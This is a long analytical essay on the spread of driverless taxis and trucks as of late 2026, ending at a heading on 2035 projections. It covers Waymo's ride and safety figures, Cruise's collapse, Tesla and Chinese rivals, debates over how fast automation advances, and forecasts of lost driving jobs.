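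Companies usually publish good numbers, so the silence suggests slow growth, though it doesn't prove there was none. The California filings described below show about 357,000 rides a week in September, in a state that had around 2,150 of Waymo's 3,800 cars. That is 166 rides a week per car, or 24 a day. If cars in the other states were equally busy, the national total would have been roughly 630,000 a week. It was probably lower, because some of those cars had only just started operating in new cities.

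In the autumn, Waymo was thus between half and two-thirds of the way to its target of a million rides a week. Reaching it with 4,000 cars would take 36 rides a day per car, about 50% more than the California cars provided. Waymo will miss the target unless it receives a very large delivery of vehicles in December. Herger estimated a much higher total, around 4 million rides a month (more than 900,000 a week), by scaling up a figure of 1.4 million a month for the Bay Area. But that figure must be too high, because the whole of California averaged only about 1.3 million a month in July and August.

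In the table, weekly rides per car more than doubled between May 2024 and April 2025, from about 70 to about 170. Since then rides per car have stayed level or fallen, so Waymo has grown mainly by adding cars. By the summer of 2026 about 300 of its cars were Ojais, its new purpose-built van, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

### What California's filings count

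The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies that carry passengers for hire in the state, requires robotaxi operators to report every quarter. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the filings for the third quarter of 2026. These filings contain the most reliable figures on driverless taxis in the United States, because Waymo must report exact totals even in bad months.

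In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, its highest monthly total in the state and 50% more than a year earlier. This total counts each completed trip once, however many passengers are in the car, and excludes trips with a safety driver.

Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the third quarter as a whole, 3% fewer than in the second. Average weekly rides fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September, only 8% above April's peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and began gradually returning to them at the end of July, which fits the timing of the dip.

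Hubbard also points out that protests in Los Angeles cut ridership in the summer of 2025, which somewhat inflates the third quarter's 53% growth over a year earlier. September's 50% is the fairer figure. Both are far below the tripling of 2025. Still, a business growing 50% a year doubles in about 21 months, and few taxi companies have ever grown that fast with more than a million rides a month.

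Rides also got longer, from an average of 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25. Total driving rose 18% to 33.3 million miles even though rides fell, and nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger. The number of census tracts Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 in five counties to 6,298 in 18, after the commission approved a large expansion in August. The state redacts the number of trips in each tract, so the data show where Waymo is allowed to operate but not where people are riding.

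### Cruise

For a time Waymo had a close rival in San Francisco in Cruise, a local startup that General Motors had bought in 2016. In 2022 Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in a large US city, at first only at night and in the quieter parts of town. It grew faster than Waymo and aimed for $1 billion in yearly revenue by 2025. On August 10, 2023, California's utilities commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides all day and all over San Francisco. By then Cruise was also operating in Phoenix and Austin and preparing to open in several other cities.

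A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

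The aftermath did as much damage to the company as the crash. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video to officials over a poor internet connection, and had not described what it showed. Cruise stopped driverless work across the country within two days of the suspension, and it recalled all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

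In about eleven weeks in 2023, Cruise went from having permission to serve all of San Francisco around the clock to having no driverless service anywhere. It resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024 but never carried paying passengers again. On December 10, 2024, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, announced that it would stop funding it because of the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Waymo was then the only company with a sizable driverless taxi business in the United States.

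### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in every car, at first in the front passenger seat. Musk planned to begin with 10 to 20 cars and have 500 by the end of the year. In January 2026 the company began offering the public rides with no employee aboard, and by early June the service covered the whole Austin metropolitan area. However, only about 20 cars were running without a supervisor, according to a report in a Chinese business newspaper by 刘 (2026), *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*. At the time, the state's register listed 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos. Tesla had also withdrawn 158 cars with safety drivers from the San Francisco Bay Area.

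Two weeks later the register showed 69 Teslas, and Axios listed driverless Tesla service in Houston and Dallas as well as Austin. Outsiders still had difficulty telling which cars had supervisors. In late August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

Miles driven are a better guide for this period. Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July and passed a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By October the total was about 3.3 million, so the cars had driven roughly 70% of it since September 3. Waymo was then about 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

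The number of cars has since jumped. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the state's list included that many in late November, 285 of them added on a single day. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla maintains its own entries on the list, and some of the cars may still be parked at the factory. Riders who log the cars they see had spotted 518 and will have missed some, so the number at work was probably between 500 and 1,100, up from about 20 in June. If it is near the top of that range, Tesla now has more driverless cars in Texas than Waymo had there in June. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many rides they give.

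Zoox, which Amazon owns, has also built a car without a steering wheel, in which passengers sit facing each other. It began giving rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to selected riders in San Francisco that November, as *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch* (2025) reported. The rides were free because Zoox still needed a federal exemption from vehicle safety standards before it could charge for them. In Axios's June 2026 index, which gives most weight to driverless service that earns revenue, Zoox ranked below fifth-placed Tesla.

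### China, the Gulf and London

Three Chinese companies rank between Waymo and Tesla in that index: Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, then Pony.ai and WeRide. The index scores companies without giving fleet sizes or ride counts, so it shows their order but not how far apart they are.

Apollo Go is the only one of the three that gives rides on Waymo's scale. It began charging for rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, when Waymo's paid driverless service was still limited to Arizona. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, and a total of 17 million rides since the service began. Waymo gave about 15 million in all of 2025, so the two were closer than American coverage usually suggests. However, Waymo's weekly figures count paid rides, while Baidu's count "operational" rides, some of which may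 have been free. There is also no regulator's count to check Baidu's figures against.

Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. It charges for driverless rides in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide had about 750 robotaxis that autumn and has expanded abroad more than the others. It won a permit for commercial service without safety drivers in Abu Dhabi and started carrying Uber passengers there without safety drivers in November 2025. Dubai also has commercial robotaxis, according to the IEA. According to Axios, Uber, Lyft, Bolt and the Southeast Asian company Grab are among the ride-hailing firms that now work with the Chinese operators in Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

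The IEA put the world's robotaxi fleet at 8,000 cars in 2025, more than double the year before. Waymo had at most 3,000 of these, which leaves at least 5,000 for everyone else. The three Chinese companies' own counts for that year add up to about 3,000, including a little over 1,000 for Baidu. The remaining 2,000 probably belonged to smaller Chinese operators or still had safety drivers, so 8,000 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of cars with nobody at the wheel.

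Europe started later, and the IEA had recorded only testing there before London got its first automated taxi services in September 2026. The services run under a pilot scheme that the British government brought forward because the main provisions of its Automated Vehicles Act were not due to take effect until late 2027. A pilot in one city will not change the world total much. Waymo also intends to run in London, but Hong reported that it had not yet expanded overseas at the end of October.

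### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks also haul freight commercially, but there are far fewer of them than driverless taxis. The IEA mentions early deployments in China, Europe and the United States.

Aurora made its first driverless runs at the end of April 2025, carrying goods about 240 miles on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. About three weeks later, the company put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks. Aurora insisted that this observer did not drive, but with an observer on board the company saved nothing on wages.

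Aurora extended its driverless truck runs to El Paso in the autumn of 2025 and early in 2026 opened a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The trip takes about 15 hours, and federal rules let a truck driver spend only 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. A person driving alone therefore has to stop overnight, while a driverless truck can keep going.

By January 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a human driving. A long-haul driver covers around 100,000 miles a year, so in nine months the whole fleet did roughly the work of three or four drivers. Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Even if each truck did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 600 people in an occupation of 2.2 million.

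Kodiak, which Axios' index ranked first among truck operators in June 2026, began driverless work in easier conditions than Aurora did. Since around the start of 2025, its trucks have carried sand for oil drilling on private roads in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico, with nobody aboard. By that autumn it had ten trucks working there for one customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, which had ordered 100. The roads are rough and dusty, but they have little traffic and the trucks go slowly. Kodiak usually reports hours of driverless work instead of miles, which makes it hard to compare directly with Aurora. Its early work is better evidence than Aurora's that a company can remove the person entirely, but weaker evidence about the interstate highways where most long-haul drivers work.

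### The share of taxi and ride-hailing trips

No US agency counts every taxi and ride-hailing trip, so an estimate of the driverless share nationwide has to start from a company that publishes its ride count. Lyft reported 828 million rides for 2024, nearly all in the United States, and estimates of its share of US ride-hailing range from about 25% to 30%. That implies about 2.8 billion to 3.3 billion US ride-hailing trips a year, or 53 million to 64 million a week.

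Waymo's 500,000 rides a week would then be between 0.8% and 0.9% of the total, and the higher estimate of 630,000 would be between 1.0% and 1.2%. Including ordinary taxis and the growth in ride-hailing since 2024 would lower these shares. Tesla's mileage up to October was too small to change the result. About 1% of US rides, or slightly less, are driverless. At that level, robotaxis could take work from many drivers in a few cities without noticeably changing the national count of jobs.

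In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo may provide about 15% of taxi and ride-hailing trips. The Bay Area has about 1,200 of the 2,150 Waymos in California, so if rides are proportional to cars, it gets about 200,000 of the state's 357,000 weekly rides. The city's transportation authority estimated in 2017 that ride-hailing cars made 170,000 trips within San Francisco on a typical weekday, twelve times as many as taxis. Together they made about 184,000 trips a day, or 1.3 million a week. The 15% figure is crude. Some of Waymo's rides are in San José or along the Peninsula, which makes the true share lower, but the pandemic cut travel in the city and may have left fewer trips overall, which would make it higher.

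YipitData, a research firm that uses card payment data, estimated that Waymo took about 27% of ride-hailing spending inside its San Francisco operating area in spring 2025, more than Lyft. The IEA also reports that Waymo overtook Lyft there that year to become second to Uber. Waymo charged higher fares than its rivals, so its share of trips was smaller than its share of spending. Together, the estimates suggest that between one in seven and one in four ride-hailing trips in San Francisco has no driver, at least 15 times the national share.

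## The view that driving shows automation to be slow

Google announced its self-driving car project in 2010, and in 2026 about 1% of US ride-hailing trips had no driver. Some AI researchers expect automation to be about as slow in other work. They argue that an impressive demonstration is weak evidence of when a machine will be reliable enough to work alone, and they use driving as their main example.

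### Karpathy's perfect ride

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had earlier ridden in one of Google's self-driving cars. It drove him around Palo Alto for about 30 minutes, on highways and city streets, and nobody had to intervene. In a June 2025 talk quoted in Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*, he said the ride was in 2013 and had convinced him that self-driving was imminent.

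He told the story again that October to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Some jobs have "a very large demo-to-product gap", he said, especially those in which failure has serious consequences. He calls closing this gap a march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and engineers then have to reach 99%, 99.9% and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

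Karpathy also told Patel that driverless cars were "nowhere near done", because the fleets were small, the cars lost money and people in remote centers still helped them. He said that instead of removing drivers, the companies had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He would consider self-driving finished when people no longer need a driver's license. By that definition, the effort that began with a self-driving truck at Carnegie Mellon in 1986 is still unfinished. But he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system.

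He expects professional software to follow the same path, because one bad line of code can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a coding agent works much faster than a person. If it writes fifty times as much code, a mistake that a person makes once in seven years would happen about every seven weeks.

Patel's main objection was that self-driving engineers spent much of the decade teaching cars to recognize objects and use common sense, which newer AI models can already do. Using such a model in a new job might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy replied that the models still had many gaps, though he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical. He has also praised coding agents, saying in remarks collected in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that the most skilled users gain much more than a tenfold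 speedup while remaining responsible for the quality of the code. A worker who checks a machine's output can thus supply the missing nines of reliability and still need fewer colleagues. This was never possible in a taxi, because a safety driver has to be present for every minute of the trip.

### What each nine is worth

Each nine added to a machine's reliability cuts its failure rate to a tenth. At 90% reliability it fails once in 10 attempts, at 99% once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000.

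Nines of reliability matter most in long tasks. Suppose a task has *N* steps, each step succeeds with probability *r*, and a single failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, the task succeeds with probability *r*^*N*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
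| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a single error ruins a task, a machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail most tasks that take 100 steps. To have the same chance of success on a task of 1,000 steps, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time.

The table's success rates are too low for work in which mistakes can be undone. A machine that makes an error in 1% of its steps, but catches nine out of ten errors before they do harm, has an effective reliability of 99.9% per step, which raises its success rate on 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Catching errors in time is much harder in traffic, where a car may have a second or less to correct itself. Whether other jobs need this much reliability is a separate dispute.

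By the same formula, an observer has to see about 30 perfect rides in a row to be 95% confident that a car completes at least 90% of its rides. The number rises to about 300 for 99% and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Karpathy's one perfect ride was weak evidence even for the 90% level.

### Brooks's low bar

In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used driving to estimate how soon general AI could arrive. He reasoned that an AI with all of a person's abilities could drive a car, so "a self driving car is certainly a lower bound on human level intelligence", though he thought it a very low one. Since Urmson expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread everywhere, Brooks concluded that general AI would take at least that long. In an earlier survey, experts' average estimate of when general AI would arrive was 2099. Brooks had answered 2200, and later wished he had said 2300.

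The logic is sound, but it uses the wrong date. Urmson was estimating when the cars would be everywhere, which depends on factories and permits as well as on whether a machine can drive. Waymo's cars have carried the public with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The argument also applies only to AI that can do everything a person can. A program can take over a translator's work without being able to drive, and even Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of Brooks's skepticism, accept that translators and copywriters have lost many jobs.

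Brooks has scored his own forecasts every January since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also reviews 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. His own record on taxis is mixed. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi would take passengers between any two points they chose in a major US city before 2032. In 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like such a taxi service, eight years early, but he refused to count it fully because people still helped the cars remotely. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, but by November Tesla had driverless taxis in eight cities.

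His complaint about remote help matters more because he thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money. He described an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back on his steep street. He stopped the car by walking straight at it, and he assumes a remote worker eventually told it to turn around. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

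Brooks wrote that the cars were believed to need remote advice every few miles. That may have been true of Cruise in 2023, but it is not true of Waymo. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, which Hubbard calculates as 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. At that rate across the whole fleet, the 70 or so remote workers on duty in February, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*, would each have had fewer than two requests an hour. The state's count may miss advice given to moving cars, but Brooks's figure could be right only if nearly all advice went uncounted.

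### Slow learning where mistakes are dangerous

Karpathy's march of nines describes the engineering. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason why the engineering can't be hurried. They separate new AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the decision of people and firms to adopt those products. Methods can improve very quickly, they argue, while adoption takes decades.

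Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned in a few hours to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. But AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. With cars, the loop took more than two decades because a company could not put ten times as many on the streets until it knew that the current ones were safe. They find a "capability-reliability gap" in many other uses of AI too, including less dangerous ones such as booking travel, where mistakes are still expensive enough to limit learning by trial and error.

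They give another example from medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. They also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individual people will behave or fare, such as scoring defendants by their risk of reoffending, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

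In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, again listed the "speed limits" between a new ability and its effect on jobs, which include building products, reorganizing work and satisfying regulators. They noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, because US unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But national figures are a weak test, because robotaxis hardly affect them, even though they may carry one in seven ride-hailing passengers in San Francisco.

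The day after that post, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google had not released the code. But the critics accepted that there was mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. In October 2025 Karpathy had said that agents could not do an employee's work because "they just don't work". The gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably has narrowed faster in software than he expected. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which implies faster progress in software because a failed attempt at an operating system does not injure anyone.

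The view that driving has been slow to automate fits the years before 2020 better than the years since. Waymo had driven about 7 million driverless miles by October 2023 and 271 million by June 2026. Its expansion was slow until it had evidence that its cars were safe, and after that it could add cars quickly.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

In 2016 it was unclear whether anyone could gather such evidence. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do.

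They start from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call this rate *d*, so that *d* = 0.0000000109 per mile. A car with exactly that rate gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − *d*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. For a very small *d* this is almost the same as e^(−*dn*). To be 95% confident that a car is safer than this, testers need a distance over which a car that was only as safe as people would have had just a 5% chance of causing no deaths:

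e^(−*dn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *d* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to show that its death rate is below that of human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

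Waymo got around the problem by first releasing the cars in small numbers and accumulating miles while carrying paying passengers. It lists 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix through June 2026, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total was growing by more than four million miles a week and passed 275 million in July.

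Passing that number does not prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because the calculation assumes no deaths, whoever was at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo had probably driven around 360 million miles by early December 2026.

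The benchmark is also crude, since it includes motorcycles, trucks and rural highways, which are not part of Waymo's business. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. One obvious limit is that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so a safe mile in 2023 is only weak evidence about the safety of the van it uses now.

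### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all Waymo employees, compared the crashes that Waymo was required to report to federal regulators with human crash rates from earlier research. Over 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 20.

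Waymo's staff repeated the comparison as its cars drove more miles, and a peer-reviewed version covered 56 million miles. The table shows how many fewer crashes, regardless of fault, Waymo's cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 56-million-mile figure comes from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the June 2025 figures from EVMagz, and the later ones from Waymo.

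| Miles through | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | All injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7 million | | | 85% fewer |
| January 2025 | 56 million | 85% fewer | | |
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% fewer | 79% fewer | |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

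The apparent steady improvement in the serious-injury column is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected through June 2026, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The March figures also imply 3, so the percentage rose because the cars drove further without another serious crash. That is good news but could easily be luck. The 82% reduction in all injury crashes is based on about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference far too large to be luck.

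Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo announced in June 2026 that it had no serious-injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. A driver as safe as the average person would also have had none about 30% of the time. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whose comment Waymo published with these figures, was more impressed by how consistent the results were across cities.

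Waymo's employees wrote most of this research, so an outside check is important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Their crash rate was higher than that of human drivers in Austin, but Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles there even by the middle of 2025. The independent estimate supports Waymo's finding that its cars are much safer than human drivers. It is lower than 82% partly because it includes minor crashes, which the cars avoid less often than severe ones.

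California's count is broader still, because it includes every contact, even a scrape in a parking lot or a bump from behind at a red light. Nobody records such contacts for human drivers, so the state's figures might make the cars look worse than people. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which figures exist. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, and 3.8 after adding an estimate of unreported ones.

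The comparisons cover only the places where Waymo has chosen to operate. Quartz (2026) notes that its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare enough to limit what the data can show. The transport writer David Zipper is skeptical of the wider claims that boosters and journalists have built on the comparisons, such as *The Economist*'s conclusion that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives" (Zipper, 2026). Waymo has driven too few miles to settle that question directly, but enough to show that in its operating areas its cars are involved in far fewer injuries per mile than the average driver.

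### Failures that hit many cars at once

Calculating reliability in nines assumes that failures are independent, which is roughly true of human drivers. But a thousand Waymos run the same software and call the same office for help, so many of them can fail at once.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as California law requires, but sometimes to ask a remote worker for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then changed the software to give the cars information about power cuts and have them ask for confirmation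 less often.

Brooks, who lives in the city, thinks an earthquake would be worse, because it could also cut off the phone network and keep the remote staff from working. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, but Brooks objects that this gives people who will be overwhelmed in a disaster the extra job of moving stuck taxis. San Francisco's fire department had already complained in 2023 about dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its crews' way.

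Recalls show the same weakness. In February 2024 Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because the software mispredicted how a truck towed at an odd angle would move. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars, nearly its whole fleet, because they had driven past stopped school buses. In both cases the remedy was a software update, which can correct a mistake in every car, whereas one person learning not to pass a school bus does not change how other people drive.

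The longest interruption of 2026 was Waymo's pause in freeway rides, which began in May. Waymo had offered those rides to the public only since late 2025, and its cars kept serving city streets during the pause. Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but mistakes are more dangerous at 65 miles per hour.

### Whether every nine costs the same

Each nine will probably take more work than the last, because engineers fix the failures they can find, and each nine makes the remaining ones ten times rarer. To see 30 failures, they need 30,000 miles of driving if a car fails once every 1,000 miles, but 30 million if it fails once every million. A test fleet of fixed size would therefore need ten times as long for each nine as for the one before. Karpathy's rule can hold only if companies keep multiplying their test miles, with more cars or with simulated driving.

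Up to 2020, the record fits his rule fairly well. Patel's figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles is about one in 100,000 four-mile rides, or five nines of reliability. If the car Karpathy rode in had reached the first nine in 2013, and Waymo's cars were about as reliable as people when they opened to the public in 2020, Google and Waymo added four nines in seven years. Each nine then took a little under two years, close to the pace at Tesla. Both assumptions are guesses, and an error of one nine in either would change the result by several months per nine.

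Since 2023 the rule has not described Waymo's work. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, about the same advantage as in the first study, although the company now has 38 times as many miles to learn from. Its engineers seem to have used that experience to extend the same quality of driving to Austin, Atlanta, airports, and freeways, where they had a setback. This expansion doesn't add nines of reliability, but it has taken years of work, and it determines how many drivers a robotaxi service can compete with.

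Other measures changed at quite different rates. Collisions in California fell from about 10.3 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third, and four quarters of decline at that rate would add almost one nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold reduction in collisions. Requests for remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters. That rate partly reflects Waymo's choices, since the December blackout showed that the company had set its cars to request help even in situations they could usually handle.

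The companies disagree about whether newer AI makes each additional nine of reliability easier to reach. Tesla and some startups train a single neural network to turn camera images or other sensor data directly into steering. Waymo has tried this and says it did not meet the company's safety standard. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that several kinds of sensor are necessary, and its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says the same of detailed maps in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). According to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Waymo also calls trying to turn driver assistance into a driverless car a "false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in persuading regulators that no company can do in three years what took Waymo fifteen.

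Tesla's progress is the best available test. In June 2025 Electrek estimated that Tesla's system went a few hundred miles between critical interventions and needed to reach tens of thousands before it could drive alone, a gap of about two nines. At Karpathy's pace, closing that gap would have taken until about 2029. Tesla began carrying the public without an employee aboard seven months after the estimate, and by October 2026 its cars had driven 3.3 million miles unsupervised. Either the nines came several times faster than Karpathy's rule predicts, or Tesla launched with fewer of them than Waymo would accept. At the rate Kusano and colleagues used, human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's crash record is already long enough to show which explanation is right.

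## The view that driving jobs will now go quickly

People who expect driving jobs to disappear quickly mostly accept that driverless cars arrived late. They argue that the delay is a poor guide to what happens next, because engineers spent those years making one automated driver safe enough to work without a human, and a company can copy that driver into every car it buys. On this view, the pace now depends on how fast companies can buy cars, open depots and get permission.

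A robotaxi also gives more rides than a typical ride-hailing driver. Waymo's California cars each gave about 166 rides a week in September 2026. Someone who drives 20 hours a week and averages two rides an hour gives 40 a week, so one Waymo does the work of about four such drivers. Chang, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) note in *Global AVs*, a Goldman Sachs report for investors, that 94% of Lyft's drivers drive less than 20 hours a week.

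### Who expects this, and how soon

Drivers' unions think the displacement has already started. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, reported in August that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blamed Waymo for lower earnings. In Britain, delegates at the GMB union's conference heard in June that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs at risk, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). The IWGB, a smaller union that organizes gig workers, says in its petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that the cars will destroy "100,000s" of jobs in London.

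Both unions are counting everyone who does the work, not estimating how many will lose it. The IWGB's own figures are 300,000 drivers in Britain and 100,000 in London. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026), a column that calls the drivers' outlook bleak, counts nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers in London. Even if all of them lost their work, the total would be about 120,000.

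Uber's executives expect the same outcome much later. In September 2025 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company would have more human drivers and couriers for another five to seven years, but that "10 to 15 years from now, this is going to be a real issue" (Entrepreneur, *Uber’s CEO Says Drivers Will Be Replaced By Robotaxis*). In February 2026 he said robots could provide most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years (Angelo, 2026, *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*). In an interview in August 2026, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, gave the same range for the end of the driver's license (Fore, 2026, *The end of the driver's license*). Uber has a reason to choose dates that alarm neither drivers nor investors, because it needs drivers now and investors for its robotaxis later.

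Uber is at least spending money on its forecast. S&P Global Mobility (2026), which forecasts car sales, lists a $300 million investment in the carmaker Lucid tied to at least 20,000 robotaxis, and a deal with Rivian for 10,000 vehicles that could grow to 40,000 if the technology meets targets. Uber wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, more than ten times the number worldwide in 2025. Waymo's 2018 orders for "up to" 82,000 vehicles give reason to doubt that Uber will get them on time.

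Analysts have recently raised their forecasts, the opposite of what happened to executives' forecasts in the 2010s. In 2025 Goldman Sachs predicted that the US would have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with about 8% of the ride-hailing market. By April 2026, Chang and colleagues expected 62,750, and Goldman had raised its estimate of the cars' 2030 US revenue from $7 billion to $19 billion.

### Projections for 2035

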